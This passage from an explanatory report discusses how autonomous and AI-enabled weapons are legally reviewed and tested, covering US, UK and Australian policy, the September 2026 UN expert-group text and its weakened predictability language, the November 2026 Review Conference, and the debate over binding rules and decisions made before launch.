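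These are good questions, but most are about whether something is "sufficient", so reviewers would still have to choose a threshold. The organisation argues that reviews alone are not enough, because they only check weapons against existing law. It wants a new legal duty to keep meaningful human control over attacks, and reviewers would then apply that duty.

In *An Approach for Assessing Autonomous and AI-Enabled Capabilities within Weapons Systems*, Conn (2025) proposes assessing individual functions. Using facial recognition to find human targets is deeply controversial, while path planning generally is not. Conn warns that a focus on "lethal autonomous weapons systems" can lead reviewers to overlook other risky software, such as programs that recommend targets to people. Assessing functions would catch those programs but could miss errors that arise between functions, like the one with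 the delivery van's roof rack, so reviewers would also need to test the complete system.

Two other efforts are more practical. A UNODA list of events describes a UNIDIR field manual that presents realistic scenarios in the air, on land and at sea, with legal questions about each. The same list describes work by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute on procurement, the stage at which ministries carry out legal reviews and specify how people and machines will interact. A ministry has the most influence at this stage because it can refuse to sign a contract that does not give reviewers access to the software, the test data and every later update.

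### National rules

The main American rules are in Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. The edition of 25 January 2023, cited in Sari (2026), *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapons Systems*, requires designs that allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

The directive calls for rigorous checks of hardware and software, followed by realistic trials. These must show that a weapon works as expected against an enemy who adapts, and that it completes its attacks within the time and area the commander intended. If it cannot stay within those limits, it must end the attack or ask the operator before continuing. If machine learning changes how the system operates, testers must evaluate it again.

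Autonomous weapons that are not exempt also need approval from senior officials, once before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The under secretary for research joins them for the first decision, and the under secretary for acquisition for the second. Exemptions include some weapons that defend bases and ships under an operator's supervision. The deputy secretary can waive the senior review when there is an urgent military need.

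The directive understandably sets no acceptable failure rate, since one number could not suit both a missile interceptor at sea and an aircraft over farmland. But this means the same officials can decide what counts as good enough and whether the weapon has achieved it. They would be easier to hold to account if they recorded the threshold at the first approval and could not relax it at the second without giving reasons.

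The Pentagon's DOT&E office issued a December 2024 manual on operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, as well as the simulation manual described earlier. Congress created the office in 1983 to oversee operational tests independently of the services that buy the weapons. It lost much of its staff after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it in May 2025 to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, about half its previous size. He also ended its contractor support. He said the office had redundant functions.

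The cut left fewer people outside the services to question their test plans, although the army, navy and air force still have their own test organisations and operational testing continues. Outside review matters particularly for learned software, because a test plan can look thorough but omit images of some conditions, such as snow.

Britain's equivalent policy, JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, dates from November 2024. It covers military AI in general, including software that does not fire weapons. Defence organisations have to appoint senior officers responsible for the ethical use of AI, and teams have to manage the risks throughout a system's life. Like the American directive, the policy does not specify how many wrongful attacks are too many.

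Australia, which is outside NATO, described its "system of control" in a 2019 paper for the UN expert group. The system begins with the law and continues through design, testing, training, mission orders and evaluation after the mission. This would suit the radar search, because a good test result protects civilians only if later orders keep the aircraft within the conditions tested.

### What states agreed in September 2026

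In a text dated 4 September 2026, the UN expert group adopted by consensus a "set of elements" for a possible instrument. The text's treatment of predictability had changed repeatedly over the summer.

| Version | What it contained on predictability and testing |
|---|---|
| June draft | A weapon's critical functions had to be adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable |
| July draft | The same four requirements, with testing in realistic and varied environments |
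| 3 September draft | Explanations of disputed terms, and a change from ensuring understanding to ensuring that understanding is possible |
| Adopted text | None of the four terms, but a requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances |

The June wording comes from the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), and the ICRC describes the July draft. In the United Nations' transcript of the 3 September session, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the chair explained that some delegations did not regard certain terms as agreed concepts of humanitarian law. He tried to keep the terms by adding definitions, but they were still removed. Human Rights Watch reports that Russia and the United States were among the states that insisted on weakening the text.

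For an evaluator, "can be understood" is a much weaker requirement than "reliable". Testers may understand that half the vehicles an aircraft flags will be civilian, but the aircraft would still be terrible. The text retains restrictions on weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law, so such an aircraft would not automatically be acceptable, but an objection to it would have to rest on distinction or precautions rather than on a separate standard of reliability.

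The July draft would have prohibited using these weapons where people cannot anticipate and limit their effects as humanitarian law requires. An earlier report by the group was more detailed. It called on states to limit the types of target and the duration and scope of operations, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report* (2023). The ICRC wanted the new text to restrict targets to objects that are military by nature, a restriction that previous drafts had included but the July draft did not.

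Human Rights Watch reports that the adopted text also lost its references to design and development. This is a pity for testers, because engineers can fix faults most cheaply at those stages. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, the chair says the elements still include measures to reduce risk at various stages of a weapon's life.

Shortly before adoption, the report's text included a paragraph on legal reviews that used the word "must". Türkiye told the group for the record that "must" reflects only the obligations each state already has, and that states such as Türkiye, which has not joined Additional Protocol I, would carry out reviews according to their own obligations (United Nations). It added that nothing in the report should require anyone to share source code or training data. On this reading, the text would not create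 a new duty to review weapons or give outsiders a way to check the results.

### The November Review Conference

The expert group's report went to the convention's Review Conference, which met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on binding rules. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which relays a Reuters report, says that around 100 countries support binding rules and that the United States, Russia and Israel are among those opposed.

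The convention works by consensus, so a single objection can block a decision regardless of the size of the majority. Before the conference, 70 of the 128 parties had already backed negotiations, but some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate". Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the conference settled on "develop" instead.

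An expert group now has two years to develop an instrument and recommend what legal force it should have, including whether it should become a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said the possibility of a binding instrument was "still open", according to Anews. Any protocol would bind only the states that chose to join it. Until then, each ministry will keep setting its own thresholds under the law that already applies to it.

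### The case that existing law is enough

Russia told delegates that humanitarian law already applies fully to weapons that use AI and that it saw no convincing argument for further restrictions. It also argued that such weapons could reduce harm in war and that each state should choose its own forms and methods of human control (United Nations). The United States and Russia both favour national guidelines over an international treaty, according to The Straits Times.

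This position has a good practical argument behind it. The rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions cover every weapon, including those not yet invented. A treaty that listed particular technologies could become outdated within a few years, while a ministry can revise its test guidance in months. National authorities also have the secret data needed for a serious evaluation.

However, existing rules do not specify how predictable an aircraft must be. A state that relies on national reviews therefore relies on thresholds that other states cannot see. Letting each state choose the form of control also permits a very weak form. Varella (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*, reports that the United States proposed replacing "human control" with "good faith human judgement and care" during the March 2026 session. An officer could act in good faith and with care while launching an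 aircraft that she cannot recall. Testers would also struggle to measure good faith, although they can measure whether a recall order works.

### The case for binding rules

The ICRC wants new law that would ban unpredictable autonomous weapons, ban those that target people, and restrict the rest. It supports a ban on targeting people because it can hardly imagine a realistic battle in which such weapons would not seriously endanger civilians or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It also fears that police forces, armed groups and criminals would acquire them. Reviewers can apply a ban on a type of target by inspecting a weapon's target profile to see whether it represents people, whereas they would need thousands of trials to estimate an error rate.

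Austria argues that states need legal clarity and that many national interpretations could undermine the law (United Nations). Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint appeal with Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, called for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol, because without a mandate discussions would stall while development continued. The delay is a real drawback, though a treaty without the main military powers would not directly bind the forces most likely to use these weapons in large numbers.

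Even under binding rules, someone would have to choose the numbers. A treaty that required weapons to be "adequately predictable" would leave reviewers to decide what was adequate. It could still make their decisions easier to compare, for example by requiring them to state a threshold before testing, report the upper limit as well as the measured rate, and repeat the review after certain updates.

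### Can a person decide everything before launch?

The ICRC holds that people must make the legal judgements about an attack and cannot hand them to a machine. Since nobody intervenes after activation, the officer must be satisfied at launch that every possible strike would be lawful. The law professor Aurel Sari challenges this view in a Lieber Institute post.

Sari divides the attacker's duty to verify a target into four tasks: gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding whether that kind of target is lawful, and confirming that the particular object is the one the attack should hit. The officer can decide before launch that military radars are lawful targets, but she cannot yet confirm that a vehicle the aircraft has still to find is a radar rather than an ice-cream van, to use Sari's example.

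Sari illustrates this with Harpy, an Israeli weapon that circles over an area, compares radar signals with a stored library, and dives on a match. People build the library and set how close a match must be, but the weapon does the final matching and breaks off if the radar stops transmitting. If the law reserved every legal determination for people before launch, he argues, no autonomous weapon could be lawful, a conclusion the ICRC itself does not reach.

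He sees three ways to deal with judgements that can only be made after launch. The weapon can return the decision to a person, which slows the attack. It can make the judgement itself, which is beyond current technology for proportionality. Or it can break off the attack whenever it meets a situation it cannot handle. For the radar search, the third option resembles the officer's rule against attacking if anyone is within 30 metres, but it would have to be stricter. Sari points out that expected damage to a civilian building also calls for a proportionality judgement, so the aircraft would have to leave many radars alone.

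Sari is right that some checking has to happen after launch. The officer can still decide in advance which checks the machine must pass and remain responsible for relying on them, so checking after launch doesn't necessarily hand the legal decision to the machine. The ICRC's proposed limits on targets, area and time would make it more realistic for her to decide in advance, since she would have fewer possible strikes to consider.

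Both positions depend on test evidence. Under the ICRC's approach, the officer needs this evidence to judge every possible strike before launch. Sari would let a weapon take over a verification task only if the operator can anticipate how it will perform and account for its performance afterwards. He based that condition on the draft's requirement of predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability. States removed those four terms less than two weeks after he published the post on 25 August.
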